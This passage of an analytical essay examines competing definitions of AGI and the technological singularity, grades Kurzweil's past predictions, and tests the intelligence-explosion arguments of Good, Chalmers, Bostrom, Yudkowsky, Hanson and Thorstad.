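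Some claims need no such argument because they don't depend on the choice of scale. For example, the date on which a system first beats the world champion is the same on every scale. Ord also shows that if a quantity would pass every limit by a certain date, its logarithm would too. But a claim of faster-than-exponential growth may not hold on both scales, because a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm doesn't even grow exponentially.

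### Five definitions of AGI

"Artificial general intelligence" is a good term to try all these tests on, because influential groups have written conflicting definitions of it.

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Two economists could disagree about whether a system meets this definition, even though it sounds measurable. "Most" might refer to hours, wages or occupations, and the charter doesn't specify which humans to compare with. The threshold may also shift, because the price of a task usually falls when machines take it over, so the work that people still do makes up more of the economy's value.

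OpenAI's dealings with its investor Microsoft produced a much sharper standard. According to *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the two companies reportedly treated AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. This standard can be checked against financial accounts, but it has almost no construct validity as a measure of intelligence. As Hendrycks and colleagues observe, the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A brilliant system that its makers gave away would fail the test. A profit figure is still quite a good explication for a contract, which has to settle what each party owes the other. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Like a jury, a panel can reach a verdict without a sharp definition.

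In 2023, Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for rating AI systems. They separated how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can handle, and set the levels by comparison with people. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. They placed the leading chatbots of the time one level lower, at "Emerging AGI". That rating is now mainly of historical interest, but the distinction between performance and range has lasted.

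Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of human test results, and gave each 10% of the total score. A score of 100% means AGI. The last column below gives alternative weights that *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) offers as an illustration.

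| Ability | GPT-4 (2023), out of 10 | GPT-5 (2025), out of 10 | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8% |
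| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |
| **Total, equal weights** | **27%** | **57%** | |
| **Total, alternative weights** | **30%** | **64%** | |

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AGI had already arrived. According to the university's account of their essay, they look for breadth across many fields and depth within them, and sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that leading models had reached the lower two tiers, and said that few humans reach the highest.

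Applied to the best models of around 2025, these definitions lead to very different conclusions:

| Definition | What it counts | Were these models AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Unclear without data on how much work they could take over |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, as reported | Profit | No, OpenAI was losing money |
| Morris and colleagues | Rank among skilled adults, over a wide range of tasks | Not at the "Competent" level |
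| Hendrycks and colleagues | Scores on ten human abilities | No, GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth of performance | Yes |

François Chollet, an AI researcher, would add a row for how efficiently a system learns new skills, which is how he defines intelligence. In 2025, the best entry in his competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy.

Aguilera Briones tried a similar exercise with one popular claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so this is more an illustration than a finding. It does show that the claim misleadingly invokes the "well-educated adult", the demanding standard that Hendrycks and colleagues use, while dropping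 the requirement to match that adult across the board.

### The AGI definitions under the tests

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is the most detailed, so critics have the most to examine. It is mostly operational. Anyone can set the tasks and grade the answers, although the researchers accept that graders will sometimes differ. They also predicted that no system was likely to score 100% within a year.

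Its construct validity is harder to judge. Mental abilities tend to be correlated in people, so a modest set of tests is enough to learn a lot about what someone can do. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination hardly ever found in a healthy adult, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that a system is 57% of the way to a human mind. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many AI abilities rise together as developers use more computing power in training, so abilities may be partly correlated in machines too. They also warn that one ability can mask the lack of another. For example, a system with no lasting memory can seem to remember by rereading a huge transcript each time.

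They say that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile. They also compare a mind to an engine, which its weakest part holds back. If that comparison is right, the lowest score matters more than the sum. By that standard GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero, which hides two years of rapid progress.

The test of scale is also a reason for caution about extrapolating from the total score. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the total rose by about one percentage point a month, and a straight line through the two scores would reach 100% early in 2029. But a third of the rise came from adding the ability to process images and sound, and nothing suggests that gaining the points for long-term memory will take the same effort.

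As an explication, the definition is exact but strays from what most people mean by general intelligence. One of its hundred percentage points depends on how quickly the system can move a mouse pointer. A full score also requires mastery of every ability on the list, which many graduates lack. Chen and colleagues reasonably argue that a standard for general intelligence shouldn't demand what individual people can't do, since people are the one accepted example of it. On the other hand, Hendrycks and colleagues give separate names to several ideas that others group under "AGI", including an AI that can run all of AI research without people and an AI that makes human labour uneconomic, so readers can consider each one separately.

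The substitution tests are most helpful with the dispute between Chen and colleagues, who say AGI is here, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who say it isn't. If neither side could use "AGI", "intelligence" or "understanding", they would be left with claims that could all be true of one system. Chen and colleagues would say that the models converse fluently, win olympiad medals and solve advanced problems in many fields. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would say that the models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks, rely on people to set and check their work, and become unreliable when conditions change.

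The remaining dispute is partly a factual one about how serious those weaknesses are, and newer evidence counts against the critics. They played down AI's mathematical results as isolated solutions to sometimes obscure problems. AI has since settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and AI systems complete long stretches of research with little supervision. Further tests of the models will not settle the rest of the dispute, which is about which abilities deserve the name.

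### When the definition changes

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a charge that resembles Lakatos's account of a degenerating programme, in which changes protect a belief without predicting anything new. They say that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people have weakened the term as commercial incentives grew. If supporters can redefine AGI whenever a date approaches, then "AGI by 2027" can't fail. Sceptics can protect their view too, by deciding that whatever AI has just mastered never required general intelligence, even if it once seemed to need a human mind.

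The history doesn't fit this charge neatly. One of the earliest definitions, by the physicist Mark Gubrud in 1997, already referred to usefulness in industrial and military operations, so economic definitions aren't simply a late corruption. About two decades ago, a survey collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence itself. To show that a programme is degenerating, a critic has to compare earlier and later statements by the same person or organisation. Showing that Chen's definition differs from someone else's isn't enough, because Chen and colleagues may never have held the other one.

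Defenders of a changing definition can reply that it is a target, not a hypothesis, and so can't be refuted. Hempel thought that scientists had to revise their definitions as their theories grew, and they often have. The metre was once the length of a metal bar, but since 1983 physicists have defined it by the distance light travels in a tiny fraction of a second. No one considers that change evasive. The new metre matched the old one as closely as anyone could measure, which is what Bridgman asked of a new method, and it allowed more precise work.

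The reply is correct about definitions, but a target with a date is a forecast. Suppose a company said in 2020 that it would build AGI by 2027, and by AGI it meant systems that outperform people at most valuable work. An olympiad medal in 2027 wouldn't make that forecast come true, even if "AGI" had come to mean something easier by then. The company may use the new definition for its next forecast, but it should score the old forecast by the old definition and say so when the two definitions give different results.

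Aguilera Briones would also ask who wrote the definition, who may revise it, who profits from a verdict and who certifies that verdict. A company's gain from announcing AGI doesn't make the announcement false, but the company shouldn't be the only judge of its truth, particularly if it can change the definition first.

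## The technological singularity: one word for several claims

"Singularity" is harder to define than AGI. Definitions of AGI all try to describe a machine, but writers have used "singularity" for different claims about the course of history, some of which conflict. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, and a blog post, *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), lists nearly twice as many.

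### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with his late colleague John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam's account of the conversation doesn't mention intelligent machines.

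Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made superhuman minds central to the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that technology would soon create minds more intelligent than ours, which would then set the pace of progress. He called their arrival a singularity because at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." Vinge thought von Neumann had used the word for ordinary progress, which without superhuman minds would bring only a glut of technical riches.

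The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word famous with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined it as a future period of change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed," as quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* He based this prediction on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, so information technology becomes exponentially cheaper and more powerful. When one method reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, another takes over.

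### Claims that share the word

Yudkowsky complained about people who mash these ideas into "Singularity paste." In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the research group he co-founded, he separated three claims and gave each a modest and a strong version:

| Claim | Modest version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when inventions will arrive |
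| Prediction horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future very strange | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, until physical limits intervene |

The modest versions support one another, but the strong versions tend to conflict. Moore's law, for example, is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Someone who extends it to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, is making a prediction about a period that is unpredictable under the strong version of the prediction horizon. They are also assuming that superhuman engineers will improve chips no faster than human ones did.

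The claims are compatible if each covers a different period. Vinge followed the hardware trend up to the first superhuman minds and said he didn't know what would come next. Kurzweil can't divide the periods this way, because he puts the singularity in 2045 and makes forecasts for long afterwards. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has a chapter on 2099, and in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) he calculates that computers will reach their physical limits late this century. If those forecasts are justified, 2045 is not a horizon beyond which prediction is impossible.

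Vinge didn't keep to the strong version either. In the same essay, he discusses human extinction, asks how superhuman minds might treat us, and says people can still influence the outcome by setting the initial conditions. None of this would make sense if the future beyond that point were completely unknowable. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version with the chess computer Deep Blue. Only an equally good player could predict its moves, but a weaker player could predict that it would win.

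One of Sandberg's nine meanings places the singularity at the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, where progress is fastest and begins to slow. This is almost the opposite of runaway progress, so someone who says "we are near the singularity" may expect progress to speed up or to slow down.

### A singularity without infinity

In mathematics, a curve has a singularity where it rises to infinity. A few people have fitted such curves to history. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that past estimates of world population fitted a curve that would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They put the date in their title, partly as a joke. Sandberg notes that population left the curve around 1970. It is now a little over eight billion.

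Hardly anyone predicts infinite technology. Sandberg found few if any people who thought it plausible, and Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes it now. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the word "singularity", argued against it in an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, saying it was hard to justify equations in which knowledge becomes infinite on a particular date. He preferred doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate grows exponentially but the total stays finite at every date.

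Even that result depends on the convenient assumption that computing resources follow a fixed exponential path, whatever happens to knowledge. In Kurzweil's model, knowledge grows faster as these resources increase. Sandberg points out that if knowledge also helped increase the resources, as one might expect, the model could reach infinity after all.

The name has misled critics as well as enthusiasts. Some critics have rejected the whole subject because nothing physical becomes infinite, but neither Vinge's claim nor Kurzweil's requires an infinity. When a quantity becomes infinite in a model, it usually means that some factor the model leaves out will become dominant before that point, and the model may still be accurate until then.

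### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's dates

Vinge gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years. Vinge wrote of the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." This was a risky prediction in 1993, and the period it covers runs until the end of 2030.

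He also predicted that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex machines. The speed of individual processors did stall around 2005, mainly because faster chips overheated. Engineers responded by running many processors side by side, an approach today's AI depends on, so total computing power kept rising. Vinge hadn't said which measure of performance he meant, so a critic could cite processor speed and a supporter could cite total computing power.

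The event is also loosely defined. Vinge allowed for four routes to it: computers, networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. By that measure, the event happened before the period he predicted. If the consequence he expected occurred, a runaway that ends the human era, it would be much harder to dispute.

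Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by then, meaning that judges who converse with it can't tell it from a person. They negotiated detailed rules in advance, which made the prediction falsifiable in Popper's sense.

Kurzweil expected researchers to get there by working out how the brain operates and copying it. In 2011 Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected that the brain looks more complicated the more scientists learn about it. Fookeer's student essay *Is the Singularity Problem Just Fiction?* describes this "complexity brake" and Kurzweil's reply, which compared technological progress to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable even though the motion of each molecule isn't. Both sides were partly wrong. The brain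 remains largely mysterious, as Allen and Greaves expected, but companies built today's AI without understanding it, by training large neural networks on vast amounts of text. Although Kurzweil was wrong about the method, he was right that cheap computing would matter enormously, and his date looks far more reasonable now than it did in 2011.

Kurzweil has already considered a near miss. In a film he made, an AI fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil says his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because he takes Kapor to be implying that success is centuries away, if it ever comes. This is a fair comparison of the two views, since success in 2033 would be much more surprising on Kapor's. It is also a reason to record the lost bet separately, because otherwise missing the date would not count against Kurzweil's prediction.

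IBM's *What is the technological singularity?* gives 2045 as Kurzweil's date for the singularity. *The Singularity Is Near* predicts that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was when the book was written. Kurzweil got this figure by counting calculations per second. People could check it, but it measures hardware capacity, and a machine can perform many calculations without doing anything intelligent.

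### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, have had several graders:

| Grader | Statements | True, at least roughly | False, at least roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |

Kurzweil judged the remaining predictions in his tally partly correct, while the volunteers found the remaining ones in theirs impossible to decide. Kurzweil's earlier tally comes from *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the results from both groups of volunteers. Armstrong organised the first group, which used a five-point scale from true to false.

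The graders didn't agree on how many predictions the book contained, and splitting a forecast into several predictions can change its score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though the only bold part of the forecast had failed.

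They also treated dates differently. Kurzweil counted twelve predictions as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years, and he said the book had specified decades, not years. But he told Fortune (2017) that 78% had been correct "exactly to the year." His forecast of a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009 shows how much the verdict depends on whether the error is measured in years or in speed. IBM planned to have one running in 2012, so Kurzweil considered himself a few years out. In late 2010 the fastest machine managed about an eighth of that speed, and one critic called the same forecast "laughably wrong".

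Most of the other disputes are about what ordinary words mean. Kurzweil marked the prediction "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. He also said that three-dimensional chips were in common use, but Rennie cites a market survey's forecast that they would make up about 6% of the non-memory semiconductor market by 2015. The volunteers may have made some mistakes because they didn't know about new products, and Kurzweil may have thought such products more widespread than they were.

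None of these scores measures how hard the predictions were. Armstrong judged even 30% far better than chance because many of the predictions were specific, but it would be more useful to compare them with what a well-informed engineer would have predicted in 1999. Rennie makes this kind of comparison for Kurzweil's celebrated 1990 forecast that people would use portable computers to reach international networks. In 1987, the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers. But the *New York Times* reported that year that hopes of anything similar in the United States had proved illusory, so the forecast deserves some credit.

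Kurzweil did worse over a longer period. Armstrong later recruited 34 volunteers to grade the predictions for 2019, and they judged about half plainly false. Kurzweil had wrongly expected convincing virtual touch and carbon nanotube chips. He was right that neural networks would be widely used, which few people would have guessed in 1999. His prediction that most teaching would be remote came true a year late because of the pandemic, so it would have been weak evidence for his law even if a grader had accepted it.

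### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil also plotted major past events, from the origin of life to the computer, against the time until the next one. The gaps shrink so regularly that the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which seems to show billions of years of acceleration.

The obvious objection is that the gaps between events depend on which events are chosen. Suppose a historian picks events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years ago. Each gap is half as long as the one before, so the pace of change appears to keep doubling. A historian in the year 1000 who chose events the same way would have found change accelerating toward the year 1000. People do tend to favor recent events, because they know more about them and find them more important.

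Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* by plotting fifteen lists of events from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists differed in details but all showed acceleration. This answers the charge that he picked the events to suit himself, but it doesn't remove the bias toward recent events, because all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same date.

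The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had gathered many of these lists himself and drew a different conclusion from them. Sandberg describes how Modis estimated the complexity that each event added and found that an S-shaped curve fitted best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major change doubles every decade. Modis objected that the lists weren't independent, and he also criticised Kurzweil's method and the assumption that technology is accelerating at all. Other attempts to find a pattern in historical turning points have given still other answers:

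| Forecaster | What he counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gerald Hawkins | Five fundamental shifts in human thinking | Shifts crowd together toward 2053 |
| Laurent Nottale and colleagues | Economic crises | Crises crowd together toward about 2080 |
| David LePoire | Advances in physics | Progress peaked around 1925 |

A better test starts with a measurable quantity. The economist Robin Hanson found that estimates of world output over two million years best fit a series of steady growth rates, with output doubling every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up in rare jumps separated by long steady periods. Hanson thinks another jump could come this century. His data are therefore consistent with a dramatic change, but they don't support the smooth curve that Kurzweil needs to date it.

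### Which claims earned their evidence

The best-supported claim is also the narrowest. It is that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, and that this would bring machines close to human intellectual ability within a few decades. Vinge and Kurzweil predicted dates that many experts then thought absurd, and AI systems now solve famous mathematical problems. People who expected such machines to take centuries, or never to arrive, were much less accurate. The evidence is weaker for Kurzweil's stronger claim that the growth rate itself keeps rising, since computing has kept getting cheaper since the mid-2000s but has not clearly done so at a faster rate.

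The claim that technological change in general is accelerating has lasted partly because it is hard to test. Kurzweil limits his law to information technologies, but says that other fields, such as medicine, can become information technologies. If a field improves slowly, a supporter can say that it hasn't yet become one. Kurzweil did make a testable prediction in 2001, that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. The actual gains were far smaller, and he later moved the date to around 2029.

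The idea of a prediction horizon persists because its supporters can retreat from a strong version, "nobody can know anything", to a weak one, "the future will be strange". The weak version was also true before the Industrial Revolution.

Accurate forecasts of computer prices are weak evidence about whether machines that improve machines would cause runaway improvement. Sandberg doubts that historical growth data can support or refute the claim that they would. That claim needs a separate argument, and I. J. Good gave one in 1965.

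## The intelligence explosion as a verbal argument

Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made his argument in three sentences of a 1965 article. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design still better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He concluded that people would never need to invent anything again.

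Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. That machine will be better than people at designing machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design, and so more intelligent than itself.
4. The same is true of the next machine, and of each one after it.
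5. Machine intelligence will therefore explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

The claim that human intelligence would be left far behind follows from the definition, since the first machine already far surpasses everyone. The explosion is a further claim, and steps 1 to 4 don't establish it. Suppose we could score intelligence, and the first machine scores 100. If its successors add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, each machine will design a better one without end, but none will reach 120.

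To get an explosion, Good needed several premises that he didn't state:

- Intelligence is a single quantity, so each machine is better than the last in the same respect.
- Skill at designing machines depends mainly on that quantity.
- Each gain makes the next one at least as easy to achieve.
- Nothing else, such as a shortage of computers or the time that experiments take, holds the process back.

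Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, question the link between intelligence and design. They separate an individual's intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems using tools and other technology. Human intelligence has changed little over recorded history, while human techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does, so they expect machines to take a long time to overtake people at it. This is a reason to expect machines to pass slowly through the human range, but it is less informative about what happens afterwards.

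### The premise that gains stay proportionate

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument in *The Singularity* so that opponents could attack it one premise at a time. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless a "defeater" prevents it. He limited defeaters to things like disasters, lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. If anything that could stop the process counted as a defeater, his claim would be trivially true.

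Earlier advocates made riskier predictions about dates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in a 1996 essay Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky reasoned that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work. Once computers did that work themselves, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year, and the next six months, so speed would become infinite after four years. Because speed has units, the weak point in this argument is easy to find. Designers who think faster still have to wait for somebody to build the chips. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. Good's missed date is weaker evidence against his framework than it may seem, because his argument about the explosion starts only once the first machine exists.

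Chalmers also gave a name to the premise that Good's argument most needed. His "proportionality thesis" is that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one that is 10% more intelligent again. The table shows how much depends on this, if we pretend for the moment that intelligence has units:

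| Gain in each generation | Level after 2 generations | After 10 | Generations needed to reach 1,000 times the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 1.21 | 2.6 | 73 |
| 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on | 1.20 | 1.9 | Never (it levels off near 2.7) |
| 10%, 11%, 12.1% and so on | 1.22 | 4.4 | 24 |

Someone who had watched only the first two generations could hardly tell these futures apart. Even a steady 10% isn't enough for an explosion, because the pace also depends on how long each generation takes. The 73 generations would take about six years at one month each, or 365 years at five years each.

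The evidence for the thesis was thin. Chalmers pointed out that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing such systems.

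Naming the premise didn't immediately draw attention to it. Chalmers thought it was perhaps the most promising place to resist the argument, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who commented on his paper in a special issue of a journal focused on it.

### A ratio that cannot be false

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described the process with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

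Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving a system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that weighted effort it currently takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

Given these definitions, the equation is true whatever happens. Similarly, the number of loaves a bakery makes in an hour equals its hourly spending divided by its cost per loaf, but this doesn't explain anything about baking. If an AI system improves twice as fast this year as last year, one person can say that optimization power doubled and another that recalcitrance halved. They can't settle the disagreement without measuring at least one of the two separately. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, notes that Bostrom supplied no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, but still finds the ratio useful for making intuitions explicit.

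The ratio predicts something only when somebody adds how effort and recalcitrance change as the system becomes more intelligent. Suppose that the system does most of the work of improving itself, and that its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. The result then depends entirely on recalcitrance:

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Intelligence grows |
|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | To infinity by a finite date |
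| Stays the same | Exponentially |
| Rises in proportion | In a straight line |

Bostrom considered the first two cases, and Benthall worked out the last, in which there is no explosion. In Bostrom's version of the first case, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. To support this case, he argued that if the capacity of computers doubled every 18 months while the effort behind it stayed roughly constant, each additional unit of capacity must have become easier to get. Thorstad replies that the effort didn't stay constant. He cites economists who found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, and concludes that recalcitrance has been increasing.

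But the same figures show recalcitrance falling if it is measured per transistor. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, so by the end engineers were also adding about three million times as many transistors a year, with 18 times the effort. Recalcitrance per doubling rose 18-fold, as Thorstad says, but recalcitrance per transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000, which is fairly close to what Bostrom assumed. Both measures fit Bostrom's definition, because he never specified a unit of intelligence.

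Thorstad argues against measuring intelligence by counting transistors. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence grew in proportion, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Few people would accept this, and anyone who does should explain what such a number means.

His other evidence also depends on the choice of scale. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear performance gains on several tasks, including chess, Go and weather prediction. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, makes the same observation about chess, where Elo ratings rose almost linearly for over thirty years. But the odds of winning grew exponentially, as in Ord's chess example. Neither scale measures how much a better AI system speeds up building the next one.

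Bostrom also gave specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, a system that had learned from a small collection of text might improve quickly by reading the whole Library of Congress. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant objected that such gains can happen only once and had probably already happened. This looks right, because developers now train AI systems on vast amounts of text. That training greatly improved the systems before they reached superintelligence, so the same gain can't speed up a later takeoff.

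### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) borrowed a term from economics to ask what the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" would be if an AI used its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and then used the resulting intelligence to do so again.

He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to by splitting atoms is called k. A reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. With the same k but no late neutrons,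 the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same k can therefore produce growth more than a thousand times faster if each generation takes less time. An AI that improves by rewriting its software could complete each round of improvement much more quickly than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are so poor that reinvestment achieves almost nothing. If the return on work is its logarithm, for instance, a million units of work yield about 14 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 14 raises the yield by about 0.00001. In an "intelligence combustion", returns are just high enough for the world economy to keep growing exponentially, with AI gradually raising the rate. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are far above that level, and the AI can reinvest them quickly.

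Fermi's team could count neutrons, but cognition has no agreed unit. Yudkowsky knew this and declined to define intelligence strictly, because he thought a definition is part of a theory and would prejudge the answer. For other purposes he defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which roughly means achieving goals in many fields without wasting computation. He admitted that this definition didn't correspond very directly to most of what historians can observe.

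He had good reason to be wary, because some critics had defined self-improvement in technical ways that made rapid self-improvement mathematically impossible. Such a proof doesn't rule out a program that falls outside the definition but can still design powerful new technology. But without a definition of intelligence, nobody can calculate k for an AI or find out whether k has passed 1.

Yudkowsky therefore proposed that each side write down a curve relating investment to returns, and say which past observations would have shown it to be wrong. The history of chess programs seems to favour the fizzle. Human evolution seems to count against it, because the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step before, though he called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". The proposal didn't produce a prediction by itself, but supporters of an explosion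 who followed it would have to risk being wrong in a way that Good did not when he wrote "unquestionably".

### Swapping "intelligence" for "betterness"

In 2011 Robin Hanson tested the argument by replacing "intelligence" with "betterness". In his version, somebody discovers the basics of a theory of betterness. She uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also better at developing theories of betterness. After a few rounds she is so much better than everyone else that she can take over the world. Hardly anyone worries about a "betterness explosion", because "better" covers so many unrelated things that we have no reason to expect one theory to improve them all.

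Hanson thinks "intelligence" is nearly as broad. In his view it means being good at many mental tasks, which takes many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it. He accepts that if a drug has left somebody barely able to think, removing it will improve nearly all their abilities at once, but nobody can then make them a genius the same way. He thinks people should want clearer signs of a powerful general theory of intelligence before fearing an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't claim that one is impossible.

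One reply is that nothing connects better tea with better cars, whereas many mental abilities might share a common mechanism. AI developers have since found something close to such a mechanism. Training large neural networks with more data and computing power has improved programming, translation, mathematics and many other abilities together, without the kind of theory Hanson had in mind. This is evidence against his claim that there is no single place to improve intelligence. He also doubted that one small project could outgrow the rest of the world, which he had debated with Yudkowsky in 2008. That doubt is less affected, because the improvement took enormous amounts of hardware and the work of many organisations.

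The best reply is to replace "intelligence" with a narrower capacity. Suppose an AI system is better than people at AI research and uses this skill to build a system that is better still. The loop no longer depends on a general quantity called intelligence, or on whether that quantity makes a system better at design. Chalmers allowed that his argument might work with another capacity in place of intelligence. Researchers can also measure skill at AI research, for example by comparing how quickly teams reach the same result with and without the system.

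This version supports a narrower conclusion, because a system could be superb at AI research and mediocre at diplomacy. The claim that it will surpass people at nearly everything requires separate evidence that its other abilities will improve along with its research ability. This version also still depends on two of Good's unstated premises: that gains don't become too hard to find, and that nothing else holds the process back.

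### Whether the gains run out

Thorstad concentrates on those two premises. He thinks other philosophers have raised reasonable doubts about whether general intelligence can be coherently measured, but he accepts the concept for the sake of argument and objects to it mainly when supporters need it to grow by factors of thousands or millions. He disputes the assumption that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. He thinks explosive growth is so unusual that its supporters need strong evidence for it.

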